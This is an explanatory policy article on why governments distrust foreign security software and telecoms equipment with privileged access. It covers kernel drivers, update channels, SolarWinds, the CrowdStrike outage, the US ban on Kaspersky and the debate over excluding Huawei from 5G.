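# Distrust of foreign security software with deep system access, from Kaspersky and Huawei to defensive AI

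## What security software and network equipment can do inside a network

Antivirus programs, network monitors and the equipment that carries mobile-phone traffic need deep access to the systems of the organisations that buy them. Governments increasingly treat that access as a national security issue when the supplier is foreign. The United States banned the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky from its market in 2024. Several countries have shut the Chinese manufacturer Huawei out of their 5G mobile networks, and China and Russia keep American products away from sensitive systems for much the same reasons. Their concern is partly with the supplier and partly with the government whose law the supplier must obey. The same concern now extends to AI systems that find software flaws or respond to attacks.

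Much of the argument is about what these products can do once installed, which depends on where in a computer or network they run.

### Why antivirus software runs in the kernel

Windows, like other operating systems, separates ordinary programs from its core, the kernel. A browser or word processor runs in "user mode," where it must go through the operating system to open a file or use the network, and where it can crash without taking the machine down. Code running in the kernel can reach everything on the device. A company whose software needs to work at that level supplies a driver, which is code that Windows loads into the kernel. Privileged access is permission to read and change nearly everything on a machine or network, beyond what ordinary programs have. A kernel driver has about as much of it as any software on a single computer can get.

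Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) sets out the practical reasons security companies have wanted kernel access. From the kernel, a product can watch every process and file and block an action before it happens. It can start early in the boot sequence, before malware that also tries to load early. It can handle heavy network traffic quickly, and it is hard to switch off, even for an attacker with administrator rights. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis*, a defence of kernel access by one of the largest American security firms, adds that an attacker can write ransomware whose changes to files show up only as low-level disk activity, which a user-mode program can hardly monitor. Both companies sell products built this way, but the technical points are not in serious dispute, and they apply whatever the supplier's nationality. The US Commerce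 Department cited kernel access in its findings against Kaspersky, but that access is common across the industry.

Watkiss's *Standing on the Windows platform, waiting for change*, from the British company Sophos, lists five kernel drivers that the company uses. One loads early and can stop Windows from loading other drivers. Two watch files and processes, and the main one can pause an action until another Sophos component returns a verdict on it. The last two intercept network traffic. Together they filter web browsing, hold outgoing connections for inspection, insert packets into the traffic and redirect some connections through a gateway. Sophos also records web traffic and DNS queries (the look-ups that turn a site's name into a numerical address) on the machine and in Sophos's cloud storage.

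### What the product sends out and what it takes in

Telemetry is the data that a product sends from the customer's systems back to its supplier. Suppliers collect it because an attack on one customer often lets them write a rule that protects the rest. Trend Micro, a Japanese security company, publishes a list of what its Windows agent (the program installed on each machine) collects. Under standard settings, this includes every program that starts, every library a program loads and every file a program creates. The agent records files that are merely opened only in "hypersensitive mode", so a change of settings can increase telemetry without new software. Many products also upload whole files that look suspicious for the supplier's analysts to examine.

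The connection works in both directions. LimaCharlie's *EDR Events* documentation (EDR stands for "endpoint detection and response", the modern successor to antivirus) describes events that an agent sends only in reply to a command, so someone at a console can query a particular machine.

A supplier uses the update channel to send new code or detection rules to products already installed. New code arrives every few weeks or months, and rules may arrive many times a day. Customers rarely review the rules before they take effect, since review would give attackers more time. Elastic, another security vendor, describes attackers who bring a legitimately signed driver with a known flaw and use the flaw to get into the kernel. The attackers depend on the delay between public disclosure of the flaw and the arrival of a rule that blocks the driver. Elastic therefore generates such rules automatically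 and ships them continuously, without requiring customers to update or change settings. It also publishes the rules, so customers can read them, though probably not before they are running.

CrowdStrike calls its frequent updates Rapid Response Content. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) lists gathering telemetry, spotting attackers and adding new detections among their uses, all without any change to the agent's code. A rules file can therefore change what the product collects as well as what it blocks. CrowdStrike stresses that these files are configuration data and that its driver contains no interpreter able to run arbitrary programs. This means a rule can only direct the agent to do things it could already do. But a product with five drivers, like that of Sophos, can already do a great deal, and the supplier can always ship new code as well.

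### What a supplier can reach in a mobile network

A mobile network has a radio part and a core. The radio part consists of the antennas and base stations, often many thousands of them, that exchange signals with phones. The core runs in a much smaller number of data centres. It checks that a phone belongs to a subscriber, tracks where the phone is, sets up calls and data sessions, and passes traffic to the internet. Equipment in the core can therefore reveal who is communicating with whom across the whole country, while a base station handles only the traffic in its own area. The encryption that protects the radio signal ends on the network's side of the link, so that traffic is readable there unless the operator or the app adds its own encryption. A central dispute over Huawei was whether 5G keeps the two parts separate enough for a state to trust a supplier with the radio part while excluding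 it from the core.

Operators usually run this equipment with the supplier's help. A support contract typically lets the supplier's engineers log in remotely to diagnose faults and install new software. A central management system can reconfigure or restart many base stations at once. The software is too large and changes too often for an operator to read line by line.

Mobile networks also have a built-in means of listening, called lawful interception. Most states require operators to be able to copy a named subscriber's calls and data for the police, and the international standards for mobile networks specify how the equipment does so. The function is designed so that neither the subscriber nor most of the operator's staff can tell when it is running.

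In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders planted software in the telephone switches of Vodafone's Greek network, which the Swedish company Ericsson had made. They used the switches' interception function to copy the calls of about 100 people, including the prime minister. Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reported in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2007 that Vodafone had not installed the management software that would have shown it the taps. The operation was discovered only after a change to the intruders' code caused text messages to fail. Nobody has shown that Ericsson took part.

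### Surveillance, sabotage and withdrawal

A supplier with privileged access can do harm by reading what it protects (surveillance), altering or breaking it (sabotage), or cutting off the protection (withdrawal).

An antivirus supplier could help its home state's intelligence service obtain documents from a foreign ministry that uses the product. The supplier would write a rule that flags files containing a certain phrase and send it only to the ministry's machines. The software already opens files to scan them, so it would find the matching files and upload them as suspicious samples. The supplier would then hand over the copies and delete the rule. The ministry's administrators would see only encrypted traffic to the address that the product contacts every day.

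A supplier could sabotage a customer by writing a rule that classifies a legitimate program as malware, such as the software that controls an electricity substation. It could send the rule at a time of its choosing, and the security agents on the customer's machines would stop the program and quarantine its file, including on the backup machines, which run the same product. The supplier could then call it a false alarm, which would be hard to disprove because honest mistakes look the same. In April 2010, an update from the American firm McAfee wrongly identified a core Windows XP file as a virus, and computers around the world stopped working properly.

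Withdrawing service takes less effort and need not be secret. The supplier's home state can forbid it to serve a country. The supplier then marks the accounts of customers there as inactive, and its servers reject the agents' next request for rules. The agents keep running for a while but miss new attack techniques. A mobile operator would likewise lose software fixes, spare parts and remote engineers, and its network would degrade over months. Suppliers already have the controls they would need. Watkiss says that Sophos can quickly disable features for a single customer, one software version or every user, using a mechanism it built to contain its own faulty releases.

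None of this establishes that any particular supplier has done such things, and the debate about foreign suppliers often blurs the difference between having the capability and using it. A product's capability follows from its design, and documentation of the kind described above can establish it. Legal compulsion depends on the home state's statutes and on whether a company there could refuse an order or challenge it in court, so even an honest supplier may be subject to it. Proving abuse requires evidence of an actual event, such as forensic traces or documents, and evidence of who was responsible. Almost every security vendor has the capability, but far fewer cases meet the standard for abuse, and in the best-known ones the supplier was also a victim.

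### Two failures of the update channel

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells a program called Orion that monitors an organisation's servers and routers and often holds the passwords to them. Those passwords gave Orion privileged access across a whole network without needing to run in the kernel. By early 2020 intruders had gained access to the system SolarWinds used to compile Orion. They installed a program there that replaced one source file with a backdoored version when compilation began and restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds began distributing the finished product in March 2020, signed with its own digital certificate, so customers who checked the signature would have found it genuine.

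The backdoor lay idle on a customer's server for up to two weeks, then sent the organisation's domain name to the intruders, hidden in DNS queries. The intruders used this to choose which victims to pursue. SolarWinds told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed the bad versions. In February 2021 the White House said the intruders had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Pursuing so few victims helped the intruders stay hidden, because nothing went wrong for most customers. The security firm FireEye found the operation while investigating a breach of its own network and disclosed it in December 2020. The United States later attributed it to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, but Russia denied involvement. The clearest known case of a state abusing a trusted update channel therefore involved an American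 supplier that did not know its updates contained a backdoor.

The CrowdStrike failure on 19 July 2024 involved no attacker. That February, the company had added a feature to its Falcon agent to detect misuse of "named pipes", which Windows programs use to exchange data. The feature's definition specified 21 input fields, but the agent's code supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months, because every rule that used the feature, in testing and in actual use, had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the agent never had to look up the missing value.

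On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two new rules, one of which specified an actual criterion for field 21. The company's automatic checker passed them because it was also built to expect 21 values. When the agent next examined a named-pipe event, it tried to read the 21st entry in a list of 20, which accessed memory outside the list. When a user-mode program does this, only that program crashes. Falcon's driver did it in the kernel, where Microsoft says code "cannot fail and restart like a normal user application", so the whole machine crashed. Microsoft independently examined crash reports and confirmed that the cause was an out-of-bounds read in CrowdStrike's driver.

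Because the driver loads early, many computers crashed again on every restart. To fix a machine, someone had to start it in a restricted "safe mode" and delete the faulty file, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices, Microsoft collaborates with Amazon and Google* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than one percent of all Windows machines. A disproportionate share belonged to large organisations that run critical services. Economy Middle East's *Microsoft reports CrowdStrike software update affected 8.5 million Windows devices* (2024) lists grounded flights, broadcasters off the air and customers cut off from healthcare and banking. CrowdStrike reported that about 99 percent of its Windows agents were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

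According to CrowdStrike's own account, Microsoft's certification programme tested the driver with the rules files current on the day of certification, so the test did not cover rules written later. CrowdStrike also did not release rules of this type in stages. After the outage, it began sending them to successively larger groups of machines and letting customers choose when and where to accept them. The outage resulted from a mistake of one field, but a supplier that meant harm could have used the same route and picked its targets.

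### Moving security products out of the Windows kernel

Microsoft met with security companies in September 2024 to discuss how their products could depend less on the kernel. It announced in *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* in June 2025 that selected partners would get a private preview of a new platform the following month. The platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026). A security product can now run in user mode, outside the kernel, and ask Windows to report or block activity involving files, processes, the registry (the Windows settings database) and certain other system objects. If a faulty rule prevents a computer from starting, Windows has recovery mechanisms meant to restore it.

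Adoption has barely begun. Sophos and Bitdefender, a Romanian firm, plan to have products on the platform by the end of 2026. CrowdStrike's product and a preview of Microsoft's own Defender are due in the first quarter of 2027, and four other vendors plan to follow in the first half of that year. CrowdStrike describes the platform as a way to "augment" its kernel protection, which suggests that its driver will stay. IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* (2026), an Italian trade report, notes that Microsoft has not banned kernel drivers in general. Apple went further on the Mac. By Watkiss's account, it gave vendors a year to move to a new interface and then removed their kernel access altogether. Microsoft's list of monitored activity leaves out network traffic, which two of Sophos's five drivers intercept, so products that intercept traffic will probably need some kernel code for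 now.

Of the three harms, the change mainly reduces sabotage, and it does more to prevent accidental breakage than deliberate breakage. A product without a kernel driver is much less likely to crash Windows through a memory error. It can still hang or apply a wrong rule, as IlSoftware.it points out, and a hostile rule could still block a hospital's records program. Microsoft also requires partners to release updates gradually and monitor the results, SecurityWeek reported in 2025. This should catch a faulty update like CrowdStrike's before it spreads. It would do little against an update aimed at a few organisations, and the SolarWinds backdoor would have passed through a staged release without crashing anything.

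Moving security products to user mode does little to limit surveillance. The platform is meant to give them the same kind of information they used to gather from the kernel, and running in user mode does not stop them from sending it to the supplier. The supplier can also withdraw its service as easily as before, since it still controls the accounts and the rules. The change slightly disadvantages states outside the United States. A security company in such a state could previously write its own driver, but on the new platform its detection relies on a component that Microsoft maintains. This adds only modestly to dependence on an American company, because Microsoft already controlled the kernel in which the driver ran.

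## The US ban on Kaspersky and the evidence behind it

Kaspersky is the best-known case of a government banning security software because of the supplier's home country. Eugene Kaspersky, who had studied at an institute run by the KGB, co-founded the company in Moscow in 1997. By 2024 it had more than 400 million users and 270,000 corporate clients. The United States restricted its software in stages over seven years, first on federal computers and then across the whole American market. Officials based their case mainly on what the company could do and what Russia could make it do. The public evidence of misuse comes almost entirely from one episode, in which files from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, ended up on Kaspersky's servers.

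### The 2017 directive, the statute and the court case

American officials began publicly voicing concern in early 2017. At a Senate hearing that spring, Marco Rubio asked the heads of six intelligence agencies whether they would install Kaspersky software on their own computers, and all six said no. In July the General Services Administration, which runs much of the federal government's purchasing, removed the company from its list of approved vendors, as the Center for Internet Security's *Cyber Alert* (2017) notes.

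On 13 September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky software under a directive, *BOD 17-01*, that its cybersecurity agency, CISA, still publishes. Agencies had 30 days to find Kaspersky products on their systems, 60 days to plan their removal and 90 days to begin it. The directive did not address Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, and it exempted the company's threat intelligence reports and training courses.

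DHS warned that the Russian government, "whether acting on its own or in collaboration with Kaspersky", could use the products' access to compromise federal systems (The Moscow Times, 2017). This wording did not require DHS to decide whether the company was complicit. Jeanette Manfra, a DHS assistant secretary, told Congress in November that the department had considered the ties between some Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence, the power of Russian agencies to compel the company's help, and the broad access that all antivirus software has.

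Congress then wrote the ban into law. From 1 October 2018, Section 1634 of the defence authorisation act for 2018 barred all parts of the federal government from using hardware, software or services that Kaspersky had developed "in whole or in part". This included embedded code, which the directive had not covered.

In its complaint against DHS, Kaspersky Lab (2017) valued its active federal licences at less than $54,000, or 0.03 percent of its annual US sales. But the United States as a whole accounted for about a quarter of the company's global bookings in 2016, and several retailers stopped selling its products after the directive. Christopher Krebs, a senior DHS official, had called the directive "a fairly strong signal to consumers".

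Kaspersky sued DHS in December 2017. In February 2018 it brought a second suit against the statute, arguing that it was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without trial, which the US Constitution forbids. A district judge dismissed both suits in May 2018, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the dismissals on 30 November.

Judge Tatel (2018), writing for the court in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, asked whether the ban's burden on the company was so out of proportion to its stated aim that the aim must be a pretext. Kaspersky had proposed milder measures, such as an expiry date, permission to sell if it left Russia, or ordinary debarment from federal contracts. Tatel answered that debarment would have stopped only future contracts and left installed copies running. He also accepted that Congress could single out one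 company when experts had warned about that company in particular. Congress, he wrote, did not have to "wait patiently for those threats to cause empirically provable consequences".

The ruling is weaker support for the later ban than it looks. The court was deciding whether to dismiss the case, so it never heard evidence on whether Russia had used the software. Tatel also thought it "worth emphasizing" that the government had stopped only its own use, and that everyone else remained free to buy Kaspersky products. Six years later the Commerce Department banned their sale in the US.

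### From federal computers to the whole market

The legal basis for the wider ban was Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in 2019. It lets the Commerce Department ban transactions in information technology from suppliers under the jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary" if the transactions pose an undue or unacceptable risk. The Justice Department asked Commerce to examine Kaspersky on 25 August 2021. Commerce sent the company a subpoena in May 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine, and met with it twice that year. The Federal Communications Commission had meanwhile put Kaspersky on its own list of security threats.

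On 5 October 2023, the Commerce Department served Kaspersky with an initial determination proposing a ban. Kaspersky replied in January 2024 with objections and offers, which the department judged inadequate. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo signed the final determination on 14 June 2024, and the department announced it on 20 June.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) barred Kaspersky from making new agreements with Americans for its antivirus or cybersecurity products, starting on 20 July. From 29 September, Kaspersky could no longer send updates to existing customers or run its cloud service on American machines, and nobody in the United States could resell the software or build it into another product. Threat intelligence, security training and purely informational consulting stayed legal. CISA's page on the old directive now describes the ban as "without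 exception", despite these exemptions.

Customers could legally keep using the software at their own risk, according to the bureau's announcement, *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024). The bureau also announced that it had placed three Kaspersky companies on the Entity List, which restricts their access to American exports. The next day, the Treasury sanctioned twelve senior Kaspersky executives, but not Eugene Kaspersky.

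### The grounds for the ban

Before setting out its reasons, the Commerce Department argued that a product may make its customers safer without making the country safer, because the risk lies in whether someone could use it "strategically to cause harm to the United States". Kaspersky had cited strong results in independent tests of malware detection, which the department did not contest. Those results matter to a household choosing an antivirus program, but a government also has to consider that in a confrontation with Russia, software that had worked well for years might fail on many machines at once or spy on a chosen few. The department was right to separate these questions. The same reasoning applies to any good foreign product, however, so the case against Kaspersky in particular depended on the three grounds that followed.

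AO Kaspersky Lab, which holds the rights to the software, is a Russian company. Its chief executive and majority owner, Eugene Kaspersky, is a Russian national living in Russia. In its case against the company, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) relied on two Russian statutes. Federal Law No. 40-FZ requires companies to assist the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic security agency. Under Federal Law No. 144-FZ of 1995, on "operational-investigative activity", they may also have to install FSB equipment for extracting information from computers. DHS took this reading from a report that Peter Maggs, an American specialist in Russian law, wrote for it in December 2017.

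In its responses to the department, Kaspersky did not dispute that it had to comply with FSB requests. Elsewhere it has argued that the main Russian surveillance laws bind telephone and internet providers, not antivirus companies. Even if that is correct, it offers limited reassurance. In 2015 the European Court of Human Rights found in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* that Russian law gave people too little protection against secret interception, partly because the security services did not have to show phone operators a court's authorisation. A company that is not shown the authorisation may never learn of an order it could challenge.

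**Access to sensitive data.** Several thousand Kaspersky employees, in Russia and elsewhere, write the code and the detection rules that reach customers' machines. The department also examined the Kaspersky Security Network (KSN), the company's telemetry service, which can send back a machine's IP address and location, details of its hardware and software, some of the websites its user visits, account names and suspicious files. Kaspersky chooses the indicators that mark a file as suspicious and can change them daily. The department wrote that someone could use those indicators to "scour user data" for sensitive material, as in the theft by detection rule described in the previous section.

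Kaspersky replied that its staff in Russia see only data they cannot tie to a particular person. The department answered that this was an internal policy, which the company's leaders could change at will. It also noted that the company's licence terms list unique device identifiers, registration details and location among the data collected. One mobile product can switch on a lost phone's camera. The department was also worried about "white-labelled" copies sold under another company's name, since a buyer might not know that the code was Kaspersky's.

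Kaspersky could install malicious code through its updates, or Russia could have it delay new detection rules for chosen customers, leaving them open to attack. When the company pointed to its safeguards against malicious code, the department answered that Kaspersky would not need to plant any. The company knows which program versions each device runs, and its scanning often gives it early knowledge of new flaws. Russian hackers could use that information to attack with their own tools. This is the department's most original argument, and inspecting Kaspersky's code would not address it.

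All of this could happen, but the department's published text doesn't claim that Kaspersky ever did any of it. Officials went further in the announcement, where Elizabeth Cannon, who ran the office responsible, said that Russia had "proven" its capability and intent to exploit companies like Kaspersky. The department put its detailed replies to the company in an appendix, which it withheld as confidential business information.

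### The NSA files

In October 2017 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hackers working for the Russian government had stolen NSA material from a contractor's home computer in 2015, apparently after spotting the files through his Kaspersky antivirus. A few days later the *New York Times* reported that the United States had learned of this from Israeli intelligence, which had broken into Kaspersky's network and watched Russian government hackers use the company's software to search computers around the world for the code names of American intelligence programmes. In a further *Wall Street Journal* report, a former American official said that the company must have known. These accounts relied on anonymous sources.

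Kaspersky published its own account that November, saying that its software had detected hacking tools on a computer near Baltimore in September 2014. The tools belonged to the "Equation Group", Kaspersky's name for a group that outside researchers generally take to be the NSA. The software flagged a compressed archive as suspicious and uploaded it for analysis. An analyst found source code and four documents with classification markings in it and told Eugene Kaspersky, who ordered the company's copy destroyed. The company said that it had shared the archive with nobody and had never written rules to find non-malicious documents by phrases such as "top secret". It added that the user had switched off the antivirus, apparently to run a pirated copy of Microsoft Office that contained a backdoor, so others could have accessed the machine directly.

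Some of the surrounding facts fit the press reports. Kaspersky had announced in June 2015 that sophisticated intruders had broken into its network. It named no country, but many researchers suspected Israel. In December 2017 Nghia Hoang Pho pleaded guilty to keeping classified material at home, and he was later sentenced to five and a half years. Press reports identified him as the man in the story. He was an NSA employee, though the first reports had called him a contractor.

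Both sides therefore agree that Kaspersky's software copied secret NSA code from a private computer and sent it to the company. They disagree about what happened next. Kaspersky might have given the files to Russian intelligence, willingly or under orders. Russian intelligence might instead have intercepted them in transit, hacked Kaspersky as the Israelis had, or used the backdoor on Pho's computer without Kaspersky's involvement. The Israeli evidence could narrow down these possibilities, but neither Israel nor the United States has published it, and the United States has not released its own assessment of the theft.

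By Kaspersky's account, the product worked as designed. Antivirus companies want new malware, and the NSA's tools were new malware. An American product on the home computer of an FSB programmer would probably behave the same way. The episode is strong evidence that antivirus telemetry can carry one state's secrets to another without anyone intending it, but much weaker evidence about Kaspersky's intentions.

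Other public evidence about the company's relations with the Russian state is mixed. In July 2017 *Bloomberg Businessweek* published internal emails from 2009 in which Eugene Kaspersky discussed a project done at the FSB's request. The company described the project as ordinary protection against attacks. In 2019 a Russian court sentenced Ruslan Stoyanov, who had led the company's cybercrime investigations, to 14 years for treason, a reminder of the pressure the state can put on the company's employees. But Kaspersky has also published research on hacking groups with suspected links to Russian intelligence, and *Politico* reported in 2019 that the company had tipped off the NSA about Harold Martin, another insider who had taken large amounts of secret material home.

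### Does the ban need proof?

Kaspersky said in June 2024 that the Commerce Department had acted on "the present geopolitical climate and theoretical concerns", according to TRT World's *US bans Kaspersky antivirus software over national security concerns*. It made much the same complaint in 2017. DHS had relied heavily on news reports, including the *Rachel Maddow Show*, and its supporting memorandum had a section headed "No Need for Evidence of Wrongdoing". Manfra testified that the government had no conclusive evidence that Kaspersky had facilitated a breach of federal systems.

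Some outside experts agreed with the company. In TRT World's *Kaspersky ban undermines global fight to combat cyber threats*, David Glance of the University of Western Australia called the 2024 ban a geopolitical move and said Washington could have asked to verify the code. The Norwegian computer scientist Olav Lysne said that action against Kaspersky would ideally have required "some solid evidence", but that states now preferred to be safe.

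The timing gives the complaint only a little support. The Justice Department made its referral six months before the invasion of Ukraine, so the war can't be why the case began, though it may well be why the result was a total ban.

Proof is hard to get. Stealing files through an antivirus detection rule leaves little trace, and a supplier that turned on its customers only in wartime would leave no evidence beforehand. A government that waited for proof would probably get it only after the damage was done. Replacing antivirus software is also fairly cheap, because many competing products are on sale. These reasons seem enough for a government to exclude a product from its own computers without proof, since no foreign supplier has a right to guard its secrets.

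A ban on sales to everyone is harder to defend. Most home users have more to fear from criminals than from the FSB, and Kaspersky protected them well from criminals. The government also let the software stay on private computers for seven years after the 2017 directive, and then allowed 100 more days of updates, which would be odd if the danger had been urgent. The best argument for the wider ban is the NSA case, which involved Pho's home computer. A rule that covers only government networks does not protect secrets on private machines.

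The department's reasoning also applies to many other countries that can compel their companies to help intelligence services. Russia differs in its record of cyberattacks, but that record doesn't quite match the department's concern about Russian suppliers. In the SolarWinds case, and in 2017 when Russian military hackers spread the NotPetya malware through a Ukrainian accounting program, Russian agencies hijacked the updates of companies outside Russian jurisdiction, without needing a cooperative Russian supplier. A supplier they can order to help would still be easier to use and harder to catch, so the risk is real. But banning Kaspersky doesn't stop Russia from hijacking other companies' updates, as it is known to have done.

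The public evidence does not establish that Kaspersky spied for Russia, so the objection is sound against that claim. It largely fails against the bans on government use. The case for the nationwide ban depends much more on how likely a confrontation with Russia seems, and the department published no estimate of that likelihood.

### What happened to American customers

Kaspersky began closing its US business in July 2024. It arranged to move its American consumer customers, reportedly about a million people, to UltraAV, an antivirus product from the American company Pango, and emailed them in early September. Later that month, many Windows users found that UltraAV had replaced Kaspersky on their computers, in some cases along with a VPN they had not asked for. Some said they had received no warning. Kaspersky said it wanted to avoid a gap in protection. Mac and phone users had to install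 UltraAV themselves.

Nobody has shown that this harmed anyone, but it was a striking use of the update channel. Kaspersky replaced one program that had privileged access with another, made by a company many users had never heard of, without asking them again on the machine itself. The department had feared that Kaspersky would put unwanted software on American computers, and the company did so while complying with the ban, though openly and with a legitimate product.

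### Other governments

Most other governments that acted against Kaspersky stopped at their own systems, and several said openly that they had no proof of misuse.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised government departments in December 2017 not to use Russian antivirus software on systems where Russian access would endanger national security. It saw no compelling case for extending the advice to businesses or the public. The Dutch government began phasing Kaspersky out of its central administration in 2018 as a precaution, but said it knew of no misuse in the Netherlands. That year the European Parliament described the company's software as "confirmed as malicious", but in 2019 the European Commission said it had no evidence of problems with the products. Canada removed Kaspersky from government phones in October 2023, although there was no sign that government information had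 leaked.

On 15 March 2022, three weeks into the war in Ukraine, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) issued a public warning advising users to replace Kaspersky's antivirus products. It said a Russian supplier could carry out attacks itself, be forced to do so, or be attacked without knowing it. Kaspersky asked the administrative court in Cologne to stop the warning but lost, and it lost its appeal in Münster on 28 April.

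German law lets the BSI warn the public about security gaps, and Kaspersky argued that nobody had found a flaw in its code. The German judges held that the software's extensive privileges, together with the risk of Russian interference, could amount to a gap even without a flaw in the code. They reached the same result as the American court for similar reasons, but the German measure was milder because customers could weigh the warning and keep the product. German journalists later reported, based on internal documents, that political considerations had played a part in the BSI's decision.

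In February 2025, Australia's Department of Home Affairs directed government bodies to remove Kaspersky products by 1 April, citing the risk of espionage, foreign interference and sabotage. Agencies could seek exemptions for purposes such as law enforcement.

States closer to the war have gone further. Romania bars public bodies from buying or using Russian security software, and has since extended the ban to private companies that manage networks holding classified information. The law expires at the end of 2026, but Money.ro's *Software rusesc interzis în România* describes a bill to extend it to 2035. Some Romanian institutions had chosen Kaspersky because it was cheap, and Bucharest's city hall had used it since 2012. Ukraine had first sanctioned Kaspersky years earlier, and in June 2026 it added the company's software and another Russian antivirus, Dr.Web, to its list of forbidden software.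 The list grew from 40 entries to 416, according to the Ukrainian reporter Сизов (2026) in *Держспецзв’язку розширила перелік забороненого програмного забезпечення та мережевого обладнання*.

### Kaspersky in 2026

The bans closed the American market to Kaspersky, but the company has survived. Its sales grew 4 percent in 2025, according to company figures in Zawya's *Kaspersky reports 2025 financial results, driving revenue to $836 mln*. Sales to businesses rose 16 percent, while consumer sales fell 3 percent, a drop the company blamed on geopolitics. In the Middle East, consumer sales grew by more than a tenth and business sales by nearly a quarter. In June 2026 the company was talking to manufacturers in India and Saudi Arabia about making hardware for its software, the Russian trade site CNews reported in *«Касперский» запускает производство на новых континентах* (2026). In October it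 announced that it had helped Interpol with an operation against cybercrime in Africa, according to CNews's *«Лаборатория Касперского» помогла Интерполу провести операцию по борьбе с киберпреступностью в Африке* (2026). Many governments outside the Western alliances evidently still consider the risk acceptable.

The US government now applies this reasoning to companies other than Kaspersky. In July 2026, DHS ordered civilian agencies to remove products from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and tools that other companies had built on DeepSeek's models, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). The department cited the Chinese government's access to private companies' infrastructure and the risk that employees' prompts would reach China.

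A week later it signed a similar order against Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup and security software. Legal 500's *DHS Extends Acronis Exclusion And Removal To Civilian Agencies* (2026) singles out the "privileged or root access" of Acronis's tools among the risks DHS cited. Acronis has Russian founders and long employed many of its developers in Russia. It announced in March 2022 that it was stopping work there, and a Swedish fund bought a controlling stake in 2024, according to CNews' *Бегство из России не помогло* (2026). Agencies must still remove its products by 27 January 2027. Kaspersky had told the American court in 2018 that Congress could have let it keep selling to the government if it left Russia, but Acronis was excluded even after leaving.

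## Which states excluded Huawei from 5G, which kept it, and why

Huawei, founded in Shenzhen in 1987, is the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment. Around 2018, as mobile operators began choosing suppliers for 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, American officials started urging other governments to keep the company out. Dozens of states have since reached very different decisions about Huawei on roughly the same public evidence. The stakes were higher than with Kaspersky, because an operator that had built its 4G network with Huawei equipment could not replace it quickly.

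### What Chinese law requires of the company

The legal case against Huawei rests mainly on China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies request that help, and Article 10 lets them work inside and outside China. Read plainly, the law would require a company that received a request to comply and forbid it from telling its customers.

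Huawei disputes this reading of Chinese law. In 2018 it gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, a declaration by two lawyers at the Beijing firm Zhong Lun. They argued that no Chinese statute authorises the government to order a manufacturer to plant backdoors or listening devices, that the intelligence law requires agencies to respect companies' lawful rights, and that this law does not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries abroad. A London law firm reviewed the declaration for Huawei, but said its review was not a legal opinion on Chinese law.

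Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, responded in 2019 that the declaration treated the statutes as if they effectively limited the government. In his view, the state and the Communist Party have many ways to pressure a company, and no company could count on a court to protect it. The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling also disagreed with the declaration, concluding that the law could reach subsidiaries outside China. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, said he would refuse any request to spy on customers. Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said in March 2019 that the government did not ask companies to spy and never would.

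Clarke's argument is stronger. The Zhong Lun lawyers may well be right that no article mentions backdoors, but a security service does not need such an article if the company cannot refuse its requests. No Chinese company is publicly known to have defeated an intelligence request in court. The 2017 law probably changed less than the debate about it implies, because the Chinese state already had similar leverage over Huawei. The change was that foreign governments now had a text to quote.

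### The evidence of misuse

Nobody has published proof that Huawei spied on or sabotaged a customer at Beijing's direction. There are, however, several press reports of varying strength.

In 2021 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* described a confidential 2010 study by consultants for the operator KPN. The consultants found that Huawei staff, including some in China, could listen to any KPN subscriber's calls and see which numbers the police were tapping. KPN said it had never found that Huawei had done so. American officials told the *Wall Street Journal* in February 2020 that Huawei could secretly use the lawful-interception functions in equipment it had sold, but declined to say whether they had seen this happen. Both reports describe what Huawei could do. The Greek wiretapping case showed that lawful-interception functions are dangerous whoever makes the equipment.

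Bloomberg News reported a more serious allegation in December 2021. Citing former officials, it said that a Huawei software update installed on an Australian operator's network in 2012 had carried malicious code, which copied communications, sent them to China and then deleted itself. According to the report, Chinese intelligence had worked through technicians who maintained the equipment. If true, this is the kind of abuse of software updates that governments fear. But the sources were anonymous, Huawei denied the story, and neither Australia nor the United States has released the forensic evidence. The report did not establish whether Huawei's managers knew.

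### Can an operator keep a risky supplier at the edge?

An operator that accepted Huawei's legal exposure could still try to limit the damage by using Huawei equipment only in the radio part of its network. That separation is harder to maintain in 5G than in 4G.

The 5G core consists of software that can run on ordinary servers, and operators can move some of it from large data centres to small sites close to users. This shortens delays that would be too long for some uses, such as controlling machines in a factory. Sensitive functions can therefore end up in many places, near base stations that another supplier may have built.

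Mike Burgess, then head of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency, said in October 2018 that the "distinction between core and edge collapses in 5G networks", and that a threat anywhere in the network would therefore threaten all of it. Simeon Gilding, who had worked on the question at the agency, later wrote that his team first looked for controls that would let Huawei in. The team then asked what it could do itself with legal power over a 5G supplier, and concluded that it could do a great deal and would probably not be stopped.

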